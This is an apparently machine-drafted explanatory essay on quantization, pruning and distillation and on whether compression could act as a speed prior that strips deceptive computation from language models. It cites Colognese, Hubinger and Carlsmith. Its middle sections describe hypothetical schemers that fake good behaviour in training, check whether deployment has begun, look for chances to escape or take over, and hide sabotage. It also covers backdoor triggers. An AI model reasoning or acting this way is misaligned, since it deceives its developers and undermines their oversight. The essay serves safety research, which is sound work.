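# Compression as a speed prior: what distillation, pruning and quantization remove from neural networks

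## How networks are compressed and what each method saves

Model compression reduces the resources needed to store or run a trained neural network. Engineers do this in three main ways. Quantization rounds the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that each takes fewer bits. Pruning deletes some of the weights. Distillation trains another network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the original, the teacher.

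People usually compress neural networks to save money or to fit them on devices with limited memory. Some AI safety researchers have wondered whether compression could also remove unwanted computation, such as reasoning about how to deceive. In this view, compression acts as a *speed prior*, a bias towards selecting whichever of several equally good programs uses the least computation. Whether this can work depends first on what distillation, pruning and quantization do to a network, and on what "less computation" means for each.

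### Where a language model spends its time

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, write such a model as a chain of functions, $f_N \circ f_{N-1} \circ \cdots \circ f_1$. Each $f_l$ is one layer, or Transformer block, and takes the previous layer's output as its input. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, has 32 layers. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens and a set of neurons transforms the result. Most of the computation in both steps is multiplying vectors by large matrices of weights. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the chain again.

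A model generates tokens one at a time, and each token must pass through the layers in order, so a 100-token answer from a 32-layer model takes 3,200 sequential layer steps. The prompt is faster to process because its tokens are all known in advance and can pass through each layer together. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) timed a 7-billion-weight Llama model on a consumer graphics card. It took 10 milliseconds to process a 200-token prompt and 310 milliseconds to generate 20 tokens.

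Most of the gap comes from memory. The card has to fetch all the weights again for each new token, and it does about one arithmetic operation per byte fetched when it could do about 165 in the same time, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle during generation. The resources needed for an answer therefore depend on four things (memory, arithmetic, layers run in series and tokens generated), and a method can reduce one of them without changing the others.

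### Quantization

A full-precision model usually stores each weight in 16 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so a 4-bit method takes a small group of weights, often 128 of them, and gives the group a shared scale $\Delta$. Every weight then becomes a whole number of steps of size $\Delta$. Lin and colleagues define the rounding, for $N$ bits, as

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

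Suppose a group of four weights is −0.80, 0.33, 0.13 and 0.04. The largest magnitude is 0.80, so at 4 bits the step is 0.80 / 8 = 0.1, and each weight is stored as a whole number of steps from −8 to 7. The weights are stored as −8, 3, 1 and 0, which convert back to −0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Rounding can therefore act as pruning, because any weight smaller in magnitude than half a step becomes zero. If the first weight had been −1.60, the step would have doubled, and the next two weights would have come back as 0.4 and 0.2, each off by 0.07. Groups are kept small because one large weight increases the step for every weight in its group.

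Rounding each weight to the nearest step ignores what the weight is for. Better methods look at the output of the layer. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, state the aim as finding quantized weights $\widehat{\mathbf{W}}$ that minimise

$$\|\mathbf{W}\mathbf{X} - \widehat{\mathbf{W}}\mathbf{X}\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ holds the layer's original weights and $\mathbf{X}$ the inputs that reach the layer when the model reads a sample of text, the *calibration data*. GPTQ rounds the matrix one column at a time and, after each column, adjusts the columns still to come so that they cancel the error. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, so that only the sum of their weights matters, and the weights are 0.33 and 0.13. Plain rounding gives 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is 0.06 short of the true sum. GPTQ rounds 0.33 to 0.3, moves the missing 0.03 to the other weight, and then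 rounds 0.16 to 0.2. The sum is now 0.5, only 0.04 off.

The difference between GPTQ and plain rounding is large on a full-sized model. Frantar and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on the 175-billion-weight model OPT-175B. The model scored 8.34 at full precision. At 4 bits, it scored 8.37 with GPTQ and 10.54 with plain rounding. At 3 bits, it scored 8.68 with GPTQ and above 7,000 with plain rounding, which left it useless.

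AWQ minimises nearly the same error by another route. Lin and colleagues rounded a 6.7-billion-weight model to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the weight channels in 16 bits. When they chose the channels with the largest weights, perplexity barely moved (22.37). When they chose the channels that received the largest inputs, it fell to 11.39. Since hardware handles a mixture of formats badly, AWQ multiplies the important channels by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. In the group above, 0.13 rounds to 0.1, an error of 0.03; doubled to 0.26 it rounds to 0.3, and halving that gives 0.15, an error of 0.02. The method searches for the factors $\mathbf{s}$ that minimise

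$$\|Q(\mathbf{W}\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{s}))\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{s})^{-1}\mathbf{X} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{X}\|.$$

### What calibration data decide

In both formulas, $\mathbf{X}$ is a very small sample of the inputs a model may receive. Frantar and colleagues used 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each from a crawl of the web, about 262,000 tokens in total. Generic text like this is still the default, according to *QDA* (2026), although text generated by the original model can work better. The error is computed only on the calibration text, so a method can damage weights that matter only for other inputs without increasing the error. It may also leave those weights intact by chance, because the objective doesn't favor removing them either.

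Quantization methods differ in how much they depend on the calibration sample. Lin and colleagues tested GPTQ and AWQ on business emails after calibrating them on either medical abstracts or the emails themselves. Calibrating on the abstracts instead of the emails raised perplexity by 4.9 points for GPTQ but by 0.5 for AWQ, presumably because AWQ uses the sample only to measure the average size of each input.

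The layer-wise error is also only a proxy for what people care about. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026), replacing one calibration set with another raised GPTQ's error on common text in five of six cases, yet task accuracy improved in three of the six. With the AQLM method, the error rose in all six cases and accuracy improved in five. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a particular behaviour has survived.

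### Pruning

Pruning requires a score to decide which weights to delete. The oldest score is magnitude, which marks the weights closest to zero for deletion. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, use two weights to show why this goes wrong. Suppose a neuron computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with illustrative values $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$. Magnitude pruning deletes $w_1$. But if $x_1$ is typically 50 and $x_2$ typically 1, the first term contributes 5 and the second 0.5, so deleting $w_2$ would change the output less. This problem arises in practice because large language models have a few internal features about 100 times larger than the rest.

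The alternative is to estimate how much worse the model would get without the weight. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, does this for the training loss. Near the end of training the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the estimated rise from zeroing a weight $w_i$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}h_{ii}w_i^2$, where $h_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss in that weight's direction. Curvatures of the whole loss are expensive to obtain for billions of weights. Sun and colleagues' method, Wanda, applies the same reasoning to one layer's output and scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

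$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|\mathbf{X}_j\|_2,$$

the weight's magnitude times the size of its input over the calibration data. Zeroing the weight changes the output by $W_{ij}x_j$ on each token, and the squares of those changes add up to exactly $S_{ij}^2$. A related method, SparseGPT, also takes into account how far the remaining weights could compensate. With half the weights gone, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA averaged 46.9% on seven tasks under magnitude pruning, 54.2% under Wanda and 54.9% under SparseGPT, against 60.0% before.

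Wanda's score tends to be lower for weights on rare features. If one feature has the value 1 on every token and another has the value 10 on one token in 10,000, their norms over 10,000 tokens are 100 and 10. When two equal weights connect these features to the same neuron, Wanda deletes the one on the rare feature first, even though that feature is ten times stronger when it appears. A large enough weight on the rare feature would reverse the order. The score does not account for the length of the computation a weight belongs to, since every weight stands for one multiplication, whether it helps with a quick lookup or with one step of a long inference.

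*Unstructured* pruning deletes weights wherever the scores are low, which leaves a matrix of the same shape with zeros scattered through it. Ordinary hardware multiplies by zero as slowly as by any other number. Skipping the zeros requires a record of where the other weights are, and at 50% zeros that record can take as much space as the surviving weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, found that at this level no existing GPU routine for sparse matrices beat plain dense multiplication, and they present their own as the first that does. Pruning more weights would allow a larger speedup but ruins the model. In their figures for Wanda, the perplexity of a 7-billion-weight Llama model rises from 5.47 to 7.79 at 50% zeros, 15.3 at 60% and 214.9 at 70%. CPUs gain more from scattered zeros than GPUs do. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025)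 reports a speedup of about four times with a special CPU engine, though only at 90% zeros.

A compromise is the 2:4 pattern, in which at most two of every four neighbouring weights can be nonzero. Recent NVIDIA chips have circuits for it, but measurements of the time saved differ. In *UNICOMP*, a comparison of seven compression techniques, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) measured a drop from 955 to 588 milliseconds on Llama-3.1-8B, whereas *SLEB* (2024) reports no speedup in matrix multiplication at batch sizes from 1 to 128. The difference probably comes from the workloads. Von Rad and colleagues fed in 1,024 tokens and generated only 16, so most of the work was multiplying large matrices, where the circuits help. Generating a long answer on a lightly loaded machine is closer to the conditions in *SLEB*.

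*Structured* pruning deletes whole parts instead. Removing attention heads or neurons makes a layer narrower, and removing layers reduces the number of sequential steps. Both leave a smaller dense model that needs no special routines. However, *Shortened LLaMA* (2024) found that two width-pruning methods made inference less efficient because they left matrices with dimensions that GPUs handle badly, often ones not divisible by 8.

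Removing layers lowers a model's quality. Yun and colleagues choose which layers to remove by comparing the vectors that enter each layer on calibration text, and treat layers with similar inputs as redundant. They warn that layers with similar inputs do not necessarily perform the same function. Even with layers chosen this way, removing 7 of the 32 layers from Llama-3.1-8B without retraining raised its average perplexity from 8.5 to 42, and the three rival methods did worse. Engineers who remove this many layers normally retrain the model afterwards, often by distillation.

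### Distillation

A student learns by matching the teacher's predictions. The standard measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives the next token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the student gives it $q(v)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and the teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A student that assigns 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. A student that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 favors "yes", as the teacher does, but still has a loss of about 0.14 because it gives "no" only a tenth of the teacher's probability. The loss is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total loss over every position in a large body of text.

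That is *logit distillation*, named after the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. It requires access to the teacher's full distribution. In *sequence distillation*, the student is trained only to predict text that the teacher wrote. In the two-token example, that text would contain "yes" nine times in ten and "no" once, and the student would have to learn the proportions from these samples. This matters a lot for rare behaviour. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.001, a logit-distilled student is trained on that probability every time, but the token appears in sampled text only about once in a thousand draws. Neither method directly compares the student with the teacher on prompts that are missing from the training text.

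A student smaller than its teacher often begins as a pruned copy of it, as in NVIDIA's Minitron models, which start from half of Llama-3.1-8B. This route takes by far the most compute: von Rad and colleagues estimate 120 to 140 hours on about 256 GPUs for a Minitron model, while Wanda prunes the same original in 41 seconds. A student the same size as its teacher saves nothing per token, but it can start from fresh weights and learn the teacher's behaviour only from the teacher's outputs. Anything those outputs don't convey will be missing from the student unless it develops independently during training.

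### What each method saves

We can compare the methods on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, using measurements by von Rad and colleagues. The times are for 1,024 input tokens and 16 output tokens, and the arithmetic is the theoretical operation count for one pass. The last row follows from the definition of a same-size student and was not measured.

| Method | Memory in use | Arithmetic (trillion operations) | Layers in series | Tokens generated | Time |
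|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 GB | 1.92 | 32 | – | 955 ms |
| 4-bit quantization (AWQ, GPTQ) | 10.5 GB | 1.92 | 32 | no intended change | 661–730 ms |
| Pruning, 50% scattered zeros | 20.4 GB | 1.92 (half of the weights are zero, but the hardware does not skip them) | 32 | no intended change | 938–949 ms |
| Pruning, 2:4 pattern | 20.4 GB | 1.92 (special circuits skip zeros) | 32 | no intended change | 588–590 ms |
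| Narrower layers, then distillation | 13.7 GB | 1.05 | 32 | fewer only if trained on shorter answers | 664 ms |
| Half the layers, then distillation | 13.7 GB | 1.03 | 16 | fewer only if trained on shorter answers | 548 ms |
| Same-size student | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | fewer only if trained on shorter answers | – |

Quantization saves memory and the time spent fetching weights. The chip unpacks each 4-bit weight and still multiplies at the original precision, and Frantar and colleagues attribute their speedups to moving less data. With a long prompt and a short answer, unpacking can reduce throughput. AWQ handled about 38,000 tokens a second, compared with about 41,000 for the uncompressed model. Long answers should favour quantization more than the table suggests, because fetching weights is then the bottleneck. In both cases, a 4-bit model still runs all 32 layers for every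 token, so it has as many sequential steps for a chain of reasoning as it had before quantization.

The two Minitron models do almost the same number of operations, but the one with 16 layers is about 17% faster than the one with 32 narrower layers, so speed depends on depth as well as arithmetic. Only removing layers or writing shorter answers reduces the number of steps that have to happen one after another. A speed prior in the strict sense would have to penalize those sequential steps, or at least arithmetic, and the methods that are most convenient and take the least compute to apply don't penalize either.

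### Backdoors and refusals as test cases

To find out what compression removes, experimenters need a behaviour they can check for, such as a *backdoor*. A model with a backdoor has been trained to behave in a certain way only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as an odd phrase, and to act normally otherwise. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. It needs to be read alongside the rate on prompts without the trigger and the model's ordinary accuracy, because a model too damaged to write sentences would also score near zero.

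*Refusal* is a model's trained behaviour of declining harmful requests. Like a backdoor, it depends on a special class of input, and a few hundred thousand tokens of random web text may contain few requests that call for it. Developers want to keep refusals and remove backdoors, but the layer-wise error and the KL loss contain no term that distinguishes them. Both behaviours are rare on ordinary text, but neither necessarily takes much computation. Recognising a phrase may take very little, while working out how to deceive someone may take a great deal. So do any of these compression methods remove rare or intensive computation first?

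## The proposal that limited computation would crowd out deception

The idea of penalising computation comes from the theory of prediction and originally had no connection to deception. Suppose a predictor has received the symbols 0101010101. Infinitely many programs print this sequence, but they don't all continue it the same way. To choose among them, the predictor needs a *prior*, the weight it gives each program before receiving any data.

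Ray Solomonoff's prior, which dates from the 1960s, gives a program of $|p|$ bits the weight $2^{-|p|}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so short programs dominate. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a program that needs a billion years counts as much as one of the same length in bits that finishes at once. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior that also discounts slow programs. Schmidhuber (2003) argues in *The New AI* that if a machine generated the data, it presumably had limited resources, so data that are very hard to compute should be improbable. He postulates that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within time $t$ is at most inversely proportional to $t$.

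Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant that is easier to read:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The sum runs over every program $p$ that prints the data $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps the program takes. Each program has a penalty of $|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)$ bits, so doubling its running time adds as much to the penalty as making it one bit longer. Suppose one program is 100 bits long and takes $2^{20}$ steps (about a million), while another is 110 bits long and takes 32 steps. Their penalties are 120 and 115 bits, so the longer program gets 32 times the weight of the shorter one. Under Solomonoff's prior, it would get about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight.

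Schmidhuber's original version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the same sum with $2^{-2|p|}$ in place of $2^{-|p|}$. This doubles the penalty for length, so the total penalty is 220 bits for the slow program and 225 for the fast one, and the slow program again gets more weight. Which program a speed prior favors can therefore depend on how heavily it penalizes length relative to time.

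Filan and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, both priors concentrate on the fastest programs, in the sense that a program loses all influence if it falls behind the fastest by an ever-growing factor. The theorem doesn't cover a program that is always 10% slower, which keeps about nine tenths of the weight it would otherwise have. Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, so nobody can train a neural network with one. AI safety researchers adopted the preference for speed but not the algorithm, and they use the name "speed prior" loosely. The measure may be a program's running time, the number of logic gates in an equivalent circuit, or the longest chain of gates in that circuit.

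### Deception as wasted computation

Training a neural network can be thought of as a search for a program that scores well. A *schemer*, or deceptively aligned model, performs well in training so that it can later pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Its scores look like those of an honest model, but Paul Colognese, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a schemer's use of computation should put it at a disadvantage.

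He defined misbehaviour as computation that does not contribute to performance on the training metrics. Planning a deception, checking whether training has ended and trying to influence the training process would all count. If training favours the program that computes less when two perform equally well, it should select a program that only does the task over one that also does these things.

Much of this is true by definition, but the assumption that an honest competitor exists could be false. Colognese hoped that for every misbehaving program, the search space would contain another that does the same useful work and does nothing where the first one misbehaves. He acknowledged that a search over too narrow a range of programs might miss it, and that the fastest good program could then still be deceptive.

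He also distinguished two kinds of speed prior. A *maximum* speed prior limits the most computation a program can use on any one input, while an *average-case* speed prior penalises its average use over all the training inputs. Suppose there are four tasks, and the misbehaving program spends 3 extra units of computation on each task that leaves room for them:

| Task | Honest program | Misbehaving program |
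|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 5.5 | 7.75 |

A maximum speed prior penalises these programs equally, because the hardest task requires 10 units in any case and misbehaving on the easier ones doesn't take more than that. An average-case prior favours the honest program, but it penalises rare misbehaviour very little. If the dishonest program spent its 3 extra units on only one input in 10,000, its average would rise by 0.0003 units.

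Colognese considered several ways to apply such a penalty. Developers could train a small network and move to a slightly larger one only if it performed badly. This would give a maximum speed prior, but he thought repeated retraining would take too many resources to be workable. They could also let one network run several times, reading its own earlier output as a scratchpad, and increase the number of runs (*rollouts*) until performance was good enough. Penalising the average number of rollouts would give an average-case prior. Or they could use *early exit*, which attaches an output to each of the network's intermediate layers and rewards the network for answering from an early one.

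The practical versions also have weaknesses. Each additional rollout of a large network adds a lot of computation, perhaps enough to make a deceptive solution possible at the same time as an honest one. A model that was already deceptive could defeat early exit by delaying an essential part of the task until the last layers, which would give it more computation to use.

Ordinary training doesn't include any of these penalties. The 2022 essay *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* points out that a network runs a fixed number of layers, so reasoning less doesn't make it finish sooner. Scheming worsens its answer only if the computation used for scheming could have improved that answer.

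### Fast searches and simple answers

The best-known objection predates Colognese's argument and comes from Evan Hubinger, who later supervised Colognese's work. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger challenged the AI researcher Paul Christiano's conjecture that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception. He modeled the fastest program as a minimal circuit, which is the smallest network of logic gates that solves a task.

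His argument concerns tasks that require learning, such as classifying an image using labelled examples supplied with it. A circuit could store the answers to a few such problems in a table, but with enough problems the table would be larger than a learning procedure. The minimal circuit would therefore search for a *policy* (a rule for acting) that fits the examples, and then run it. Pressure to finish quickly favours a quick search, which returns a policy that is easy to find but not necessarily quick to run.

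Suppose a circuit searches for a policy and then runs it once. The search finds policy A after 1,000 steps and policy B after 100,000, and A takes 50 steps to run while B takes 10. Using A takes 1,050 steps in total and using B takes 100,010, so the fastest circuit uses A, even though A is slower to run. Hubinger expects easy-to-find policies to be simple ones. He also expects many simple policies to be deceptive, because a very simple goal is unlikely to match what the developers wanted, and a capable optimiser with such a goal has a reason to perform well in training. The speed prior selects the search, but its effect doesn't carry over to the policy the search finds. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

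The formal argument starts with a set of tasks for which the minimal circuit is a search of this kind, and assumes that the search returns a deceptive policy on at least one of them. It then joins the tasks into a single task that may start in any of them. A circuit solves the joint task exactly when it solves the original set, so both have the same minimal circuit. That circuit behaves deceptively whenever the joint task starts in a task on which the search returns a deceptive policy.

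One commenter on the essay noticed that this proof uses no property of deception or of search, and would work for any behaviour. The proof therefore depends on the assumption that such a set of tasks exists. Another commenter doubted that it does, arguing that if speed is all that matters, the fastest program should contain the result of the search but not the search itself, just as it should leave out deception. Hubinger answered with the task of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are too many such functions to store the answers, and it is hard to see what would beat a general method such as gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The commenter conceded that a lookup table would fail there but still expected good direct heuristics to be faster than learning.

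The objection is also weaker when a policy is reused. If the circuit in the example ran its policy 10,000 times, A would take 501,000 steps in total and B only 200,000, so searching longer for the faster policy would save steps overall. Hubinger's argument shows that a speed prior can't guarantee honesty, but not how often the fastest solution to a realistic task would be deceptive. Hubinger also left open that a speed penalty could be part of a solution.

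### Generalisation and memory

A strong preference for speed may also produce bad models. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) describes a program that simulates spheres bouncing in a box. If the spheres mostly hit their neighbours during training, the fast solution is to check only nearby pairs for collisions. With 1,000 spheres and ten neighbours each, this takes 5,000 checks instead of 499,500, but it fails once the spheres mix and collide with new neighbours. A preference for short programs would have favoured applying one rule to every pair. An extreme speed prior selects a table of memorised answers.

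Hubinger replies that more varied training data would include spheres that mix, so the program would have to learn the full rule. He adds that human brains generalise well even though they have a great deal of memory and very slow serial computation, which favours stored knowledge over long derivations. It is unclear how much of this generalisation is due to the emphasis on speed.

He also raises *double descent*, a pattern in which test performance first improves as networks grow, then gets worse, and then improves again. Performance is worst when the network is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, which is where a search for the smallest adequate network would stop. One reply is to limit depth instead of size, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well. A commenter similarly argued that double-descent experiments usually vary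 width, and that networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. Such networks do take about the same number of sequential steps, but narrower layers still save time on actual hardware.

The speed argument assumes that a schemer must repeatedly work out that it should perform well in training. If it can store that conclusion in memory, the only extra computation is looking it up. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests that a model with memory across training episodes may face no effective speed prior, because it can spread the computation for one long deliberation over all of them. The essay recommends avoiding such memory.

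Storing a conclusion takes up some space that a simpler model would save. A schemer also can't store everything, because when to act against its developers depends on its present situation, which it has to keep checking.

### The exchange rate between speed and simplicity

Networks already tend towards simple solutions, so a realistic speed prior would operate alongside a simplicity prior. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three programs under this combination:

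- The fast honest program stores a procedure for recognising what the current task rewards, and follows it.
- The simple deceptive program stores only a very simple goal of its own. In each episode it works out that it must pass training to reach that goal, and then works out what training rewards.
- The fast deceptive program stores the honest program's procedure, a goal of its own, and a test for whether it has left training.

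The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so it loses under either prior, though only narrowly. The simple deceptive program is slower than the honest one but may be shorter. It wins if storing the procedure carries a larger penalty than working it out again each time. The essay argues that storage probably carries the smaller penalty, because finding a fact by search means considering several wrong candidates first.

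That expectation depends heavily on how a prior converts running time into program length. In the variant that Filan and colleagues define, doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit to the program's length. If the simple deceptive program were 20 bits shorter than the honest one, it could take up to a million times as long and the prior would still favour it. A prior that disfavours deception would have to penalise time much more harshly than the theoretical speed priors do. Nobody has measured the rate that neural network training applies, which according to the essay depends partly on the architecture and loss function. Hubinger suggests counting logic gates, which penalises size and computation together and has no parameter to tune, but he knows of no reason why that balance should be right.

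In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models will fake good behaviour in training to gain power, Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate how much extra computation scheming takes. A schemer has to reason that doing well in training serves its goal, and it has to check for opportunities to escape or take over. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it needs to hide that. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input. If deciding to perform well takes ten of those steps, scheming uses about 0.1% of the computation available for the task.

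He compares this with the parameters a schemer might save by having a simpler goal. Representing a concept such as honesty should take at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001%. The extra computation, at 0.1%, is a thousand times larger, so he expects the loss of speed to matter more than the gain in simplicity. This comparison treats one per cent of computation as roughly equivalent to one per cent of parameters. Under the variant of Filan and colleagues, 0.1% more running time adds a penalty of only about 0.0014 bits, so a goal that was even one bit simpler would outweigh it.

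Carlsmith calls his calculation hazy, and notes that a network may be able to do some of the extra reasoning in parallel with the task. He also thinks both effects could be hidden by variation from other choices, such as the size of the scratchpad or when training stops. Close monitoring would force a schemer to do more reasoning, because it would have to tell real opportunities from traps and keep its story consistent. Developers could also limit a model's computation or put it under time pressure. But he warns that some of these measures come close to just using less capable models, which is a serious concern for compression as well.

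Carlsmith favoured the speed argument over the simplicity argument, but still put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better-than-human model trained with the standard methods of the time. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger says that a shift towards speed would probably increase safety, but he doubts that it could solve the problem alone.

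### What a price on components would remove

All these arguments concern which model training selects. Compression starts with a model that training has already produced. To see whether the reasoning carries over, we can imagine an ideal compressor that knows what each component of a network does. It keeps a component if

$$f \cdot \Delta L > c,$$

where $f$ is the share of inputs on which the network uses the component, $\Delta L$ is the average rise in loss on those inputs when the component is missing, and $c$ is the component's price, meaning the rise in average loss that the compressor will accept in exchange for removing it.

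In an example with invented numbers, a network has three components that use equal amounts of computation. The first is a deployment check, which tests on every input whether training has ended. For every input in the compressor's sample, it returns that training is still going on, and the rest of the network behaves just as it would without the check. The second is a refusal mechanism that declines harmful requests, which make up one input in 10,000. The third is an arithmetic skill needed on one input in 100.

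| Component | Share of inputs ($f$) | Rise in loss without it ($\Delta L$) | Value ($f \cdot \Delta L$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle deployment check | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| Arithmetic skill | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |

At a penalty of 0.001, the compressor removes the check and the refusal but keeps the arithmetic, even though losing the refusal does more damage on each input where it matters. The compressor removes the check and keeps the refusal only at penalties below 0.0005, which are too low for it to remove much else.

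The order of removal depends on the sample. If one input in 100 were a harmful request, the refusal would be worth 0.05 and would outlast the arithmetic skill. Users who want to keep refusals would therefore have to include enough harmful requests in the sample or change the loss. Real networks also share components between behaviours, so a refusal or a deployment check that relied on the same neurons as ordinary reading comprehension would be less likely to be removed than the table suggests.

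### Why a schemer's plan is not idle

The deployment check is the easiest case for the proposal because removing it changes nothing on the sample. But a schemer, by definition, performs well *because* it has worked out that good performance serves its goal, so deleting that reasoning would remove the model's reason for doing the task. Suppose this raised the loss by 3 on every input. Deleting the plan would then raise the average loss 150 times as much as deleting the arithmetic skill, so the plan would be among the last things the compressor removed.

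A speed prior compares whole programs and favours the honest one because it produces the same behaviour with less computation. A compressor that only deletes or rounds weights, by contrast, has only the schemer to work with, and removing the schemer's extra computation doesn't create the honest program's more direct method. Colognese's definition obscures this problem because it counts computation as misbehaviour only if it contributes nothing to performance. The computation a schemer uses to decide to cooperate would be wasteful compared with an honest model's, but it does contribute to the schemer's performance.

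The plan could stop affecting the model's behaviour in one situation. Carlsmith notes that once a model has stored the conclusion that it should do well in training, further training might fix that conclusion in place and discard the goal that produced it. If the stored conclusion came to drive the good behaviour while the old goal remained in the network, the goal would contribute nothing to performance on the sample, and an ideal compressor would remove it. Whether training leaves such unused goals behind is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models.

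### What actual methods rank

Actual compression methods also differ greatly from the ideal compressor. Most use the size of a weight or the error in one layer's output instead of $\Delta L$, and their scores don't account for running time. A deployment check that is active on every token may have large inputs throughout the sample. Wanda would then tend to keep the check, even though the rest of the model doesn't use the result, and would be more likely to delete the weights behind a rare refusal. Removing layers shortens the chain of computation, but it may interrupt a long calculation as easily as a long deception.

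A penalty on rollouts or late exits during training can steer a network towards an honest solution before it has settled on a deceptive one, whereas pruning and quantization act on a network that is already trained. Nothing in that training rewarded the network for keeping compute-intensive processing separate from useful processing, so compression may be unable to remove one without damaging the other. Fine-tuning afterwards could help the network find another solution, but which solution it finds would then depend on the biases of fine-tuning rather than on the compression.

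Distillation is the closest match to the original proposal because it trains a student, which can in principle learn the teacher's good behaviour without learning the plan behind it. A student with fewer or narrower layers resembles Colognese's small network. It is subject to a maximum speed prior, a fixed limit on computation per token that leaves computation to spare on every easy token. A student the same size as its teacher doesn't have even this limit. In both cases, the standard loss doesn't depend on how much computation the student uses.

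## What ordinary compression damages first

Most compressed models have no planted behaviour, so the abilities they lose show what compression methods remove by default. A computation is *rare* if few inputs need it, and *intensive* if it takes many operations or sequential steps. Recalling the capital of a small country is rare but not intensive. Adding up a long bill is intensive, though each step is ordinary. A speed prior disfavours intensive computation, whereas a method that measures damage on a small sample of text is more likely to remove rare computation, however intensive it is.

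### Atypical images

Early evidence came from image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared groups of networks, because even uncompressed networks disagree on some images when they start from different random weights. For each condition, they trained 30 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They pruned networks by gradually removing the smallest weights during training, until 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were gone.

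Average accuracy was 76.7% without pruning, 75.9% at 50% pruning and 72.6% at 90%. Hooker and colleagues tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the average. The difference was significant for 68 classes at 30% pruning, 170 at 50% and 637 at 90%. At their significance threshold of 0.05, chance alone would flag about 50 classes in 1,000, so the result at 30% means little. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

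They also looked for images on which the most common answer among the pruned networks differed from that among the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning there were 5,136 such images, about a tenth of the test set. At 50% there were 2,193, but storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 produced 2,019 with almost no change in accuracy. Many of the images counted at 50% are therefore probably ones on which the unpruned networks were almost evenly split.

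The images affected by pruning were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people, who didn't know which images were affected, to describe 1,230 images. About 59% of the affected images showed several objects that could each justify a label, compared with 40% of the others. About 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9%. For 20%, the given label was wrong or the correct one was impossible to determine, compared with 9%.

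These images are atypical, but their contents aren't necessarily rare. A photograph of a canoe and a paddle, for example, is hard to label because the task allows only one answer. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, provides more direct evidence about rarity because the affected images disproportionately had uncommon attributes. Pruning also made networks more fragile on distorted images. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy was 40% lower than that of unpruned networks on images with one kind of random noise, but only 8% lower on images with altered brightness.

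### Answers that flip

Language models show a similar pattern. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counted *flips*, the answers that compression changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. The count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another.

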